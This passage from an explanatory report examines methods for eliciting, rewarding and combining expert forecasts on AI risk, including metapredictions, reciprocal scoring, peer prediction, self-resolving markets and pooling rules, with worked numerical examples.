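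Other methods use metapredictions to decide whose forecasts should count most. Palley and Satopää (2023) weight each person's forecast so that, if everyone answered without error, the weighted average would equal the best estimate from all the panel's information. As Rilling notes, this can allow for differences in skill, but the weights are harder to estimate than a single correction.

A simpler scheme comes from Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*. They weight each forecaster by the distance between her forecast and her metaprediction, so the organiser needs no record of past accuracy. Here is how it works with three people:

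| Forecast | Expected average of the others | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 40% | 30% | 10/50 = 0.2 |
| 80% | 40% | 40/50 = 0.8 |

The weighted average is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 80% = 72%, compared with a plain average of 50%. The first person expects everyone to agree with her, so in the model she has only common knowledge. The third knows that she disagrees with most people and presumably has a reason.

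A proxy score would do almost the reverse, ranking the third person last because she is furthest from the crowd. Her metaprediction makes the different treatment defensible, since it shows she hasn't simply misjudged where most people stand. It doesn't show that her reason is good, and on a small panel one overconfident eccentric could receive most of the weight.

### Results on questions with known answers

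Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 items, with groups of 20 to 51 people. Students answered questions about state capitals, online workers answered general-knowledge questions, dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant, and students and art professionals estimated the prices of artworks. Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge.

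The art results show how common knowledge can mislead a majority. Professionals know that expensive works are rare, so each leans towards a low price, and a vote counts that one fact once for every voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, while the majority did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule removed this bias by in effect reducing the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%. A majority of AI experts may be misled in a similar way if each expert knows that dramatic predictions usually fail.

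The choice of questions probably made the gains larger, because a rule that can overturn the majority's answer helps less when the majority is usually right. Every item about state capitals named the state's most populous city, which people tend to assume is the capital. Prelec and colleagues also selected the general-knowledge questions so that the majority was wrong on about half of them in pilot tests.

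Palley and Soll ran a controlled test of probability estimates using biased coins. Everyone saw the same set of flips, some or all of them also saw extra flips, and they then estimated the chance of heads. When each person saw different extra flips, minimal pivoting reduced the typical error from 7.5 to 5.3 percentage points, according to Rilling's reanalysis. When a subgroup all saw the same extra flips, the error fell only from 9.3 to 8.5. The subgroup had information the rest of the panel lacked, but its members all had the same information, so asking more of them added nothing new.

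Martinie and colleagues recruited 500 online workers, each of whom judged whether 100 of 500 school-level science statements were true. They excluded 41 workers who admitted cheating. They used the same formula to move each method's result further from 50%. Their weighting had a Brier score about 0.06 better than the plain average and 0.03 better than minimal pivoting. It had no clear advantage over either on the easiest statements, where almost everyone was an expert. On the hardest statements, it beat the plain average by about 0.09.

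Rilling compared several methods on 12 datasets, including the same science statements. Squaring his error figures gives these Brier scores:

| Questions | Plain average | Minimal pivoting | Palley and Satopää's weights | Rilling's double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science statements, easiest | 0.102 | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.057 |
| Science statements, middle level | 0.183 | 0.155 | 0.142 | 0.132 |
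| Science statements, hardest | 0.212 | 0.194 | 0.186 | 0.178 |
| College basketball, last 16 teams | 0.190 | 0.184 | 0.180 | 0.179 |
| College basketball, first 64 teams | 0.188 | 0.186 | 0.185 | 0.186 |

The double correction was the best method on 8 of the 12 datasets, but it did badly in groups of about five people, where chance errors in the two averages are large. It reduced the Brier score by 28% on the middle level of science statements, and by 6% and 1% on basketball games, the only real events in the comparison.

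### Results on real events

Martinie and colleagues also found no significant difference between their weighting, minimal pivoting and the average on basketball games. They suggest that the panel may have contained no experts, which would leave no special knowledge for metapredictions to reveal.

*Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest test of the surprisingly popular rule on future events, in three preregistered studies. In the first, 205 students predicted American football games. In the second, 309 online workers predicted races in the 2018 US elections. In the third, 111 people, many of them from online basketball and betting forums, predicted professional basketball games. The table shows the percentage of events each method predicted correctly, and the same percentage for the statistical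 forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight.

| Panel | Events | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 216 | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| Football, top fifth on a knowledge test | 216 | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| Elections, everyone | 110 | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Elections, perfect score on a knowledge test | 110 | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
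| Basketball, mostly knowledgeable fans | 465 | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The rule had no consistent advantage with ordinary participants. With the three knowledgeable groups, it correctly predicted 12.5 more events than the majority did, out of 791 (counting a tie as half). That gain of 1.6 percentage points is small enough to be luck. The organiser would have done better in every case by using FiveThirtyEight's forecasts.

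She also needs a test to find the knowledgeable people. Among election participants who merely called themselves extremely knowledgeable, the surprisingly popular rule got 71.8% right, compared with 77.3% for a majority vote. Rutchick and colleagues describe similarly mixed results from a study of football predictions by Lee and colleagues (2018). Among self-described experts, the rule did better than FiveThirtyEight but worse than a simple majority.

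Metapredictions have had one clearer success with real events. *Whose data can we trust* cites studies in which asking people how others would vote improved election forecasts. But other people's votes decide an election, and respondents know something about how their friends and neighbours will vote. Other forecasters' opinions about an AI milestone aren't direct evidence about the milestone.

### Where the methods fail

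The first requirement is that informed people know how uninformed the others are. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, base a payment scheme on this assumption. Their example is the question of which American state is closest to Africa. Someone who knows the answer is Maine can easily guess that most people will say Florida.

Misjudging how many others share one's answer may not matter if the error is small, but a large error can change the result. Rutchick and colleagues imagine a panel on which 30% know that Reno, Nevada, lies west of Los Angeles. These people expect 15% of others to answer "west", and the remaining 70% expect 10% to do so. The average prediction for "west" is 11.5%, so the correct answer is surprisingly popular. If the informed group had instead predicted 80%, the average would have been 31%. "West" would then have been slightly less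 popular than predicted, and the organiser would have chosen the wrong answer. An AI researcher who talks mostly to other AI researchers could easily overestimate how many people share their knowledge in this way.

A minority can also know that it is a minority without being better informed. Suppose 15% of a panel says that AI is more likely than not to cause human extinction by 2100. Those people correctly predict that 15% will give that answer, while the others predict 5%. The average prediction is 6.5%, below the actual 15%, so the answer is surprisingly popular. The same thing would happen if the 15% belonged to a sect whose size outsiders underestimated. The theory rules this out by assuming a common prior, under which people disagree only because they have different evidence. The XPT's participants hardly changed their forecasts after months of argument, which suggests that much of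 their disagreement had other causes.

Like surrogate scores, these methods can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. If a whole panel puts an event at 5% and expects everyone else to do the same, the gap is zero, so pivoting leaves the 5% unchanged. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the answer that best fits the available evidence may be wrong.

Respondents may also confuse predicting the panel's average forecast with predicting the share who would vote yes. If everyone thinks an event is 30% likely, the average forecast is 30% but the share voting yes is 0%, so someone who answers the wrong question can be far off even if she understands her colleagues perfectly. People who find the task too hard may say 50%. This is fairly harmless for the surprisingly popular rule, because it moves the result towards the majority's answer. In the general-knowledge study, the average predicted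 vote was between 40% and 60% on 81% of questions, which left the rule few chances to overturn the majority.

The same guess distorts the result more when pivoting is used. Suppose a panel's mean forecast is 5%, and half of its members predict that the others will average 50% while the rest correctly predict 5%. The mean metaprediction is then 27.5%, and minimal pivoting gives 2 × 5% − 27.5%, or −17.5%, which the organiser would have to round up to zero.

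Careful respondents can cause the same problem when probabilities are very small. If a panel's mean forecast for a catastrophe is 0.4%, and its members expect an average of 1%, minimal pivoting gives −0.2%. Reporting this as zero would mean declaring the catastrophe impossible because forecasters expected their colleagues to give slightly higher probabilities than their own. Palley and Soll's coin experiments also showed that the method helped most when the chance of heads was near 50% and less when it was near 0 or 100%.

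### Few applications to AI

Researchers have hardly used these methods to forecast AI, and none of the experiments described above involved it. The nearest application is to political events. MIT's project page *bayesian truth serum* describes research on forecasting them under IARPA's Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme, which also ran the tournament that produced the superforecasters.

One reason may be the extra work. Atanasov and Himmelstein left the Bayesian Truth Serum and minimal pivoting out of their review of ways to find skilled forecasters because both require each person to give an additional answer. An expert who already spends 44 minutes on a LEAP survey might not want to give a second number for every forecast. LEAP has nevertheless asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each of its three scenarios for 2030. To apply the surprisingly popular rule, its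 organisers would also need each panelist's own choice, made at the time the predictions refer to.

The methods are most promising for questions on which some panelists have inside knowledge. An employee of an AI company who has seen an unreleased model's results knows that outsiders haven't, so her forecast should differ from her metaprediction. But if ten colleagues have all seen the same results, their forecasts together are only slightly more informative than one of them alone, as with the coin-flippers who all saw the same extra flips. Nobody has seen the relevant evidence about extinction by 2100, so a gap between forecasts and metapredictions on that question is more likely to reflect differences in outlook.

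Unlike a prediction market, the surprisingly popular rule can produce an answer to a question that can never be settled. But an organiser can only find out whether it improves AI forecasts by testing it on questions that resolve. She could ask a panel for their own forecasts and their predictions of others' forecasts on short-term questions, then later compare the corrected forecasts with a plain average. The trial would have to be large. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues, trials with 30 people and 50 questions showed a statistically significant advantage over majority voting only 40% of the time, even though every simulated person reasoned perfectly.

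## How can forecasters be rewarded when the outcome will not be known for decades?

An organiser can check a metaprediction, which is a forecast of other people's answers, as soon as those people have answered, and so can pay for it this week even if the question is about 2100. But the payments encourage good forecasts only if the best way to predict other people's answers is to predict the event itself.

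### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) proposed recruiting forecasters with strong track records, splitting them into two groups that can't communicate, and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. The payment depends on the squared distance from that median, much like a proxy score, but here the forecasters know the rule in advance, so the rule has to work even when they try to exploit it.

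Karger and colleagues argue that people who can't communicate need something to coordinate on, and that the truth is the natural choice for skilled forecasters. Each forecaster expects the others to research the question carefully, so her best guess about their median forecast is also her best guess about the event.

They illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. If all three say 0, they are in equilibrium, because nobody can gain by changing only their own answer. The same is true if all three say 100 million or 500 million.

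The equilibria in which forecasters skip the work disappear if we assume that Bob and Charlie know at least one of the three always does it, and that everyone expects careful researchers to reach the same answer. Then 500 million is the only number on which all three can agree.

This reasoning doesn't carry over easily to a real panel. One diligent forecaster can stop lazy forecasters from winning only because the prize requires unanimity. In practice, the organiser pays people according to how close their answers are to the other group's median. If 24 people in a group of 25 answer 0 and Anna answers 500 million, the median is still 0, and lazy forecasters in the other group earn the full prize. Diligent people therefore have to make up most of each group, and everyone has to expect that they do.

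### Two studies

Karger and colleagues first tested the idea on questions with known answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the price of oil, COVID-19 deaths in India and the temperature in Sydney. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. In the proper-scoring group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes would each win $100. In the reciprocal group, the same prizes would go to the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The control group had a lottery for $100 prizes, regardless of accuracy.

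The table shows the median person's error in each group, standardised so that the control group's average was 0 and its standard deviation was 1. Lower numbers are better. The medians are negative because a few very bad forecasters raised the average.

| Group | People | Error of central forecasts | Error across five quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Proper scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
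| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On central forecasts, the reciprocal and proper scoring groups both clearly beat the control group, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). Across all five quantiles, proper scoring did slightly better than reciprocal scoring (p = 0.03).

Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment schemes, points out that the reciprocal group was predicting superforecasters rather than a second group like itself. Participants may have assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth. Their instructions encouraged this by saying that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible, while the control group was told to give opinions as if talking with friends. The experiment is good evidence that people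 forecast better when they expect their answers to be compared with a respected panel's, but it is weak evidence about two groups that predict each other, and weaker still about forecasters who think the panel is wrong.

In the second study, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters did predict each other's forecasts. Over two weeks in the summer of 2020, they forecast American COVID-19 deaths as things stood, and again for what would happen if the government immediately adopted each of 11 policies or two combinations of them. The organisers couldn't have used an ordinary score, because nobody can observe the effect of a policy that the government never adopts.

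The teams ranked the policies' effects on deaths in 2020 similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined forecast was that a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would together prevent 48,000 deaths that year. The stay-at-home order alone would prevent 27,500, and a $20 billion prize for a vaccine would prevent none.

Some of this agreement was almost guaranteed. The teams could read the same epidemiological models, and a ban on gatherings of more than 10 people also stops every gathering of more than 50. Agreement also didn't make the forecasts accurate. The forecasters expected about 280,000 deaths in 2020, and nearly 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected 110,000 deaths and saw only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the small benefit of banning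 large gatherings, but several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had rated the best single policy.

Afterwards, 19 forecasters completed an anonymous survey about their honesty. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, typically by about 15%. Four people had suspected that the other team was biased, and three had thought they knew something the other team didn't.

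### When an honest forecast earns less

Suppose a forecaster believes that AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, but expects the other group's median to be 3%. If she reports 20%, she expects a squared error against that median of (0.20 − 0.03)², or 0.029. If she reports 3%, she expects an error of zero, so she earns most by hiding her belief. If the people in the other group also believe 20% and expect 3% from hers, both groups would report 3%, and the organiser would see strong agreement even though nobody believed that figure.

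Karger and colleagues' formal model softens this by assuming that forecasters also care about the truth for its own sake. A forecaster's best report is then

(α × her belief + π × the median she expects) / (α + π)

where α is the importance she attaches to the truth and π is the importance of the prize. If the two matter equally, she reports 11.5%. If the prize matters four times as much, she reports 6.4%. A larger prize may make her work harder, but it also pulls her report further from what she believes.

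Her report matches her belief at every prize size only if she expects the other group to agree with her. In the model she does, because everyone starts with no opinion and receives independent, unbiased evidence. Her own evidence is then her best guide both to the truth and to what others will say. Karger and colleagues address the problem of bias by recruiting only people with strong track records, who shouldn't expect each other to be biased. This is reasonable for many geopolitical questions but much less so for AI, where the median forecasts for extinction among the XPT's experts and superforecasters were still 3% and 0.38% after months of discussion.

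The XPT used reciprocal scoring on its long-run questions. Ezra Karger explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that participants first gave their own belief, with no payment for accuracy. They then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned more the closer they came. A participant who understood both groups perfectly would have entered about 0.4% for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts. The two numbers couldn't both have been her own belief, or both have been true. The tournament's published figures for 2100 come mainly from the unpaid answers, so reciprocal scoring did not produce the 3% and 0.38%.

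#### Private knowledge and conventions

A forecaster may also leave out evidence that the other group lacks. In Lehmann's example, a game pays two people for describing a picture the same way. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to be paid if she writes "lynx", because her partner probably can't tell one lynx species from another.

Karger and colleagues reply that a large group will probably find any useful evidence. Suppose a forecaster has read an important article in an obscure language, and each of the 50 people in the other group has a 10% chance of finding it. The chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. With a team of 12, like those in the second study, the chance is 28%. Secret evidence, such as an unreleased model's results, may not reach the other group however large it is.

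Forecasters can also coordinate on a convention without speaking to each other. In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues say it is critical that forecasters don't know each other's starting opinions, since otherwise they can replace research with a quick guess about the other team. This condition is harder to meet once an earlier panel's results have been published. Anyone who joins a new panel on AI risk can look up the XPT's medians and enter one of them, expecting others to do the same.

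### What the theory of peer prediction requires

Economists and computer scientists have studied these problems as peer prediction, a family of schemes that pay people by comparing their reports with each other's. In the original version, the organiser treats each person's report as a bet on what another randomly chosen participant will report.

Suppose many forecasters each investigate whether AI companies' safety measures would hold, and each privately reaches a "worrying" or a "reassuring" finding. The organiser knows that when one forecaster's finding is worrying, a colleague's is also worrying 40% of the time, compared with only 10% when the first finding is reassuring.

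Paying for simple agreement would fail here. A forecaster with a worrying finding still thinks there is a 60% chance that her colleague's is reassuring, so she would say "reassuring". Under peer prediction, the organiser instead counts "worrying" as a 40% forecast that the colleague will say "worrying", and "reassuring" as a 10% forecast. She then calculates the Brier score from the colleague's actual report. If the colleague is honest, the forecaster can expect these scores:

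| Her finding | If she says "worrying" | If she says "reassuring" |
|---|---|---|
| Worrying | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Reassuring | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Lower scores are better, so she does best by being honest, even when she expects to be in the minority. But this holds only if she believes her colleagues are honest too. Suppose everyone says "reassuring" regardless of what they found. Each person then has a 10% forecast of something that never happens, for a Brier score of 0.01. Anyone who switched to "worrying" would score 0.16, so nobody has a reason to switch. The average score on an honest panel is 0.11, so the forecasters earn more by all giving the same uninformative answer.

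*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) proves that the organiser can solve this problem by choosing the scoring rule carefully and slightly modifying the scheme, so that honest reporting pays more than any other equilibrium. The proof covers cases with two possible findings, where every pair of forecasters is related in the same way and the organiser knows the probabilities. For extinction from AI, the organiser has no data from which to calculate the 40% and the 10%.

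Another solution is to compare answers across many similar questions. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) uses this approach in one design. In a simple version, the organiser pays forecasters based on how often they agree on the same question, minus how often their answers to different questions agree. If everyone always says "reassuring", both rates are 100% and the payment is zero. Honest forecasters in the example would agree 83% of the time on the same question and 76% on different ones, so their payment would be positive. This method requires a long list of comparable questions, which doesn't exist for human extinction.

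Experiments offer little evidence that people respond to these incentives as the theory predicts. Kong and colleagues describe a Mechanical Turk study in which people told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. But the task took almost no effort, and nobody had told participants that honesty could be an equilibrium, so a better-designed trial might have gone differently. After reviewing the evidence, Lehmann doesn't yet recommend using any of these schemes in science, policy or business, mainly because most are so complicated that respondents can't see how their answers affect their pay. The rule for reciprocal scoring, though, can be stated in one sentence. Lehmann also cites a study of low-probability events by Atanasov and colleagues, in which people's judgments were more accurate with proxy scores than with no incentive, and about as accurate as with Brier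 scores.

### Safeguards against dishonest agreement

Keeping the groups separate and anonymous makes it harder for friends in different groups to agree on a number. Karger and colleagues also suggest using more than two groups and comparing each forecaster with randomly chosen members of the other groups. These precautions prevent private deals, but forecasters could still coordinate on a published number.

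The organiser can also include questions that will resolve soon. In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues propose asking a reciprocal version of every long-run question, which gives forecasters feedback within days. Asking reciprocal versions of the short-run questions too lets the organiser check how accurate the reciprocal forecasts are. Karger and colleagues expected reciprocal forecasts to lose accuracy more slowly than ordinary ones as the horizon lengthened, but had no data to test this.

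Forecasters can easily tell a question about next December from one about 2100, however, and may be honest only on the first. Mixing works better when they don't know which answers the organiser will check. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty even if there is only a small chance that the organiser will apply it. An organiser with ten questions that are expensive to investigate could promise to investigate one at random and pay only for that one, which would give forecasters a reason to be honest on all ten. This could work for questions about how a company tests its models, but not for questions about 2100, because the organiser can't yet find out what will happen then.

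If the groups share their reasons, forecasters who have read the obscure article no longer have to ignore it to match the other group. Karger and colleagues suggest paying forecasters for explanations that improve other people's forecasts. Suppose an explanation moves a reader's forecast from 30% to 50%. If the event happens, her Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.25, and the forecaster who wrote the explanation earns credit for the 0.24 improvement. If it doesn't happen, her score worsens from 0.09 to 0.25, and the writer loses 0.16. This discourages persuasive but misleading arguments, though only on questions that resolve. Sharing reasons also makes later agreement between the groups less informative, because both may have accepted the same bad argument.

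The simplest safeguard is to ask forecasters for their own beliefs as well as their predictions of what others will say, as the XPT did. A forecaster who believes 20% and expects others to say 3% can report both numbers. She is paid nothing for reporting her own belief, so the organiser has to rely on her goodwill, as in an ordinary survey. But she no longer has to choose between being honest and being paid, and the organiser can see from the gap between her answers that she disagrees with the group.

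### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market in which a late participant's forecast takes the place of the outcome. It works as follows:

1. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and make one forecast each.
2. After each forecast, the market ends with a fixed probability. If this is 5%, the market lasts for 20 forecasts on average, and nobody knows in advance whose will be the last.
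3. The last forecast settles the market. The organiser pays earlier participants for how much they improved on the forecast before theirs, measured against the last one.
4. The last few participants receive a flat fee instead.

If the last forecast is r, an earlier forecast of q scores r ln(q) + (1 − r) ln(1 − q). Suppose the market stands at 10% and a participant raises it to 20%. If the last forecast is 25%, her 20% scores −0.570 and the earlier 10% scores −0.655, so she earns the difference, 0.085. If the last forecast is 5%, she loses 0.077.

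A participant who believes the probability is 20% should report 20% because the last participant will know everything she knows and more. New evidence might move the last forecast up or down, but if everyone interprets evidence the same way, she should expect it to be 20% on average. She also has no reason to hide private evidence, since later participants can infer it from her forecast, whereas in reciprocal scoring the other group never sees her forecast.

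A forecaster could still try to mislead the people who come after her. Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by requiring enough independent evidence to arrive between her forecast and the last one, so they pay the final few forecasters, who can't meet this requirement, a flat fee. They prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium. Everyone repeating the opening forecast is also an equilibrium, but it is unattractive because forecasters earn nothing when nobody improves on that forecast.

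The proof assumes that participants are fully rational, have independent evidence and share a common prior. The common prior is the least plausible of these assumptions for AI risk. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.4% but expects most later participants to be worried can profit by raising the forecast towards theirs. The final number would then depend on who joined the market as well as on what they knew. A participant might also use a second account to settle her own bet. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that few experiments have tested payments of this kind, and that the results are mixed.

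### Paying for short-run indicators

An organiser who doesn't trust forecasters to score each other can pay for accurate forecasts of events that should come before the long-run outcome. In 2022, the XPT's organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, to be calculated by applying a proper scoring rule to the questions that had resolved by then.

The indicators have to be relevant to the distant risk. In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues suggest testing this with conditional forecasts. In their invented example, AI has a 50% chance of scoring above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030. The forecasts for the later steps imply a 13% risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 if it does, and about 1% if it doesn't. Whether the Boston Red Sox win the 2030 World Series would be just as easy to check, but the risk of an AI catastrophe would be the same either way.

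Karger and colleagues measure an indicator's usefulness by dividing the gap between the two average conditional forecasts by the typical spread among forecasters within each case. If the gap is 12 percentage points and the spread is 4, the ratio is 3. The ratio is about zero for the baseball question. A high ratio means forecasters expect the indicator to change their minds and broadly agree on how.

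Good indicators of AI risk have been hard to find. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Karger described a later project in which 22 people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The participants forecast events up to 2030 and said how each event would change their estimate of the risk. Even the best of these indicators was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap between the groups.

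One of the events was an independent evaluator concluding that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said this would raise their long-run estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance. Bonuses for short-run accuracy therefore give forecasters good reason to think hard about the next few years, but someone could win every bonus due in 2030 whether their long-run estimate was 25% or 0.1%.

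### LEAP's question about rapid progress

LEAP tried to make a vague long-run question scorable by having a future panel settle it. Panelists predicted what share of the panel in 2030 would choose each of three scenarios, and the average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The first version of the report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, while a footnote described it as the probability that panelists would choose "rapid".

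These are three different questions, and a consistent person can give different answers to them. In an example from a critic of the report, a panelist believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the panel will choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she thinks there is still a 20% chance that the panel will. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

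0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 36%

Her answer is well above 23% because slower progress is much more likely, so the panel has more chances to mistake slower progress for rapid progress than the reverse. Even if she thought the panel had only a 10% chance of being wrong in either case, her answer would be 28%.

LEAP asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would choose "rapid", so the best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. She expects 90% of her colleagues to choose "rapid" if it is, and 20% if it isn't. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so her best answer is the probability-weighted average, 36%. If LEAP used absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, because she thinks that result is more likely than not. Few panelists are likely to have worked this out during the survey.

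We can also work backwards from an answer to a probability. If a panelist with these expectations answered 23%, her probability of rapid progress would be only about 4%. If she expected shares of 90% and 10% instead, it would be 16%. But some panelists probably answered the simpler question of what they believed, as at least one superforecaster later said he had. For them, 23% would mean what the report originally said. Nobody can now tell how many panelists answered each question.

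The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It also defended the design on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas a vote gives a definite result that the organisers can use to reward accuracy. Karger added that a panelist who would call progress rapid whatever happened could still make a useful prediction of how her colleagues would vote. He also argued that the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings, since several pieces of evidence supported each of them.

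The vote solves the scoring problem, and the people voting in 2030 will have seen what happened, unlike the other group in reciprocal scoring. But a panelist's prediction of the vote doesn't reveal their own opinion. Someone who sees a 50% chance of rapid progress and trusts the panel to recognise it unanimously would answer 50%. So would someone who is sure progress will be slow but expects half the panel to call it rapid anyway. The organisers could tell these two apart by first asking for their own probability of rapid progress, without payment, and then paying for their prediction of the vote.

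## How should a panel's forecasts be combined into one?

The organiser of a panel usually has to report one number, and how she combines the forecasts can affect that number more than any one panelist's forecast. Suppose five people put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 3% and 20%. Common methods of combining these forecasts give results from about 1 in 21 to about 1 in 2,800.

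| Method | What the organiser does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Adds the probabilities and divides by five | 4.7% |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest, then averages the rest | 1.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and converts it back into a probability | 0.5% |
| Median | Takes the middle forecast | 0.4% |
| Extremised geometric mean of odds | Raises the pooled odds to the power 1.5 before converting them | 0.035% |

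The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. In practice, people usually work with the natural logarithm of the odds, because averaging log odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, write the plain and extremised versions of the geometric mean of odds as one formula:

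pooled log odds = α × (sum of the log odds) / n

With α = 1, this is the geometric mean of odds. A larger α extremises the result, moving it further from 50%. In the example, the average log odds are −5.3, and an α of 1.5 makes them −7.9, a probability of 0.035%. Wang and colleagues use an α of 2, which would give 0.0025%, or 1 in 40,000.

### What each method assumes about the disagreement

The mean is right if one of the five people has the correct view of the risk and the organiser has no idea which. Each view then has a 20% chance of being correct, so the overall risk is the average of the five forecasts. The highest forecast supplies 4 of the mean's 4.7 percentage points, and the low forecasts hardly affect it. If the most sceptical panelist changed her answer from 0.01% to one in a billion, the mean would fall by only 0.002 percentage points.

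The geometric mean of odds treats the disagreement as random error in estimates of the same risk, with people as likely to overstate the odds by a factor of ten as to understate them by that much. The most sceptical forecast pulls the result down about as strongly as the most worried one pulls it up. This makes the method very sensitive to tiny probabilities. Changing the 0.01% forecast to one in a billion would cut the result from 0.5% to 0.05%, and a single forecast of zero would make it zero.

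The median depends on which side of the middle each forecast is on, but not on how far away it is. Careless answers, such as the XPT participant's estimate that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live, therefore have little effect on it. But they can distort the mean. If 99 people say 0.1% and one person types 50% as a joke, the mean is 0.6%. A trimmed mean excludes the joke but keeps some of the information in other high forecasts. In the five-person example, though, the 3% forecast accounts for most of the trimmed mean, just as the 20% forecast accounts for most of the ordinary mean.

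The XPT's participants disagreed almost as much after four months of argument as before. This fits the mean, which treats forecasts as rival views, better than the geometric mean, which treats the differences between them as random error. But the mean also assumes that the most worried participant is as likely to be right as anyone else, which is often what the panel is arguing about. An organiser should at least choose her method before she sees the forecasts. Otherwise, she can change the combined forecast by a factor of more than 100 just by choosing a different method.

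### When extremising helps

Averages are too cautious when each forecaster has seen a different part of the evidence. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, give the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Two experts each see one flip, and an expert who sees heads should estimate the chance of heads at 67%. If both see heads on separate flips, their average is still 67%, but someone who knew about both flips would say 75%. If both saw the same flip, 67% would be right.

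The effect grows with the size of the panel. Suppose an event has a 50% chance before anyone looks into it, and five people each find evidence that raises it to 60%, or odds of 1.5. If their findings are independent, the combined odds are 1.5⁵, or 7.6, which is a probability of 88%. If they have all read the same report, the combined probability is still 60%. The right α is 5 in the first case and 1 in the second, and the organiser can't tell from the forecasts alone which case applies.

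Neyman and Roughgarden looked for a method that works reasonably well in both. They measured how much each method improves on ignoring the experts, as a share of the improvement possible for someone who knew all the experts' evidence and how it fitted together. With five experts, picking one at random guarantees 20% of that improvement, and a plain average guarantees about 34%. No method that uses only the forecasts can guarantee more than 36%. But if the organiser also knows the prior, meaning the estimate everyone would have made without any special evidence, she can guarantee 41% by extremising the average away from it.

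These figures are worst cases, and they hold only if each piece of evidence is less useful the more an expert already knows. That condition fails if two people each see one of two coin flips and are asked whether the flips match. Each would say 50% whatever she saw, so no formula could recover the answer from their forecasts.

For five experts, Neyman and Roughgarden's method multiplies the distance between the average forecast and the prior by about 1.53. The multiplier never exceeds 1.73, however large the panel, because extremising too much causes large errors when experts share evidence. In one of their models, a multiplier of 5 gives a perfect forecast if five experts have independent evidence, but if they all have the same evidence, it produces sixteen times the squared error of ignoring the experts and using the prior.

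#### Which way is extreme?

Their result also shows a problem with the 0.035% in the example. The usual formula moves forecasts away from 50%, which makes sense only if 50% was a reasonable estimate before anyone considered the evidence. Few people would start at 50% for human extinction. If the prior was 0.1%, the evidence raised the panel's estimate to the pooled 0.5%, and multiplying that shift in log odds by 1.5 gives a forecast of 1.1%.

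| Prior | Pooled forecast | After extremising by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.035% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.35% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

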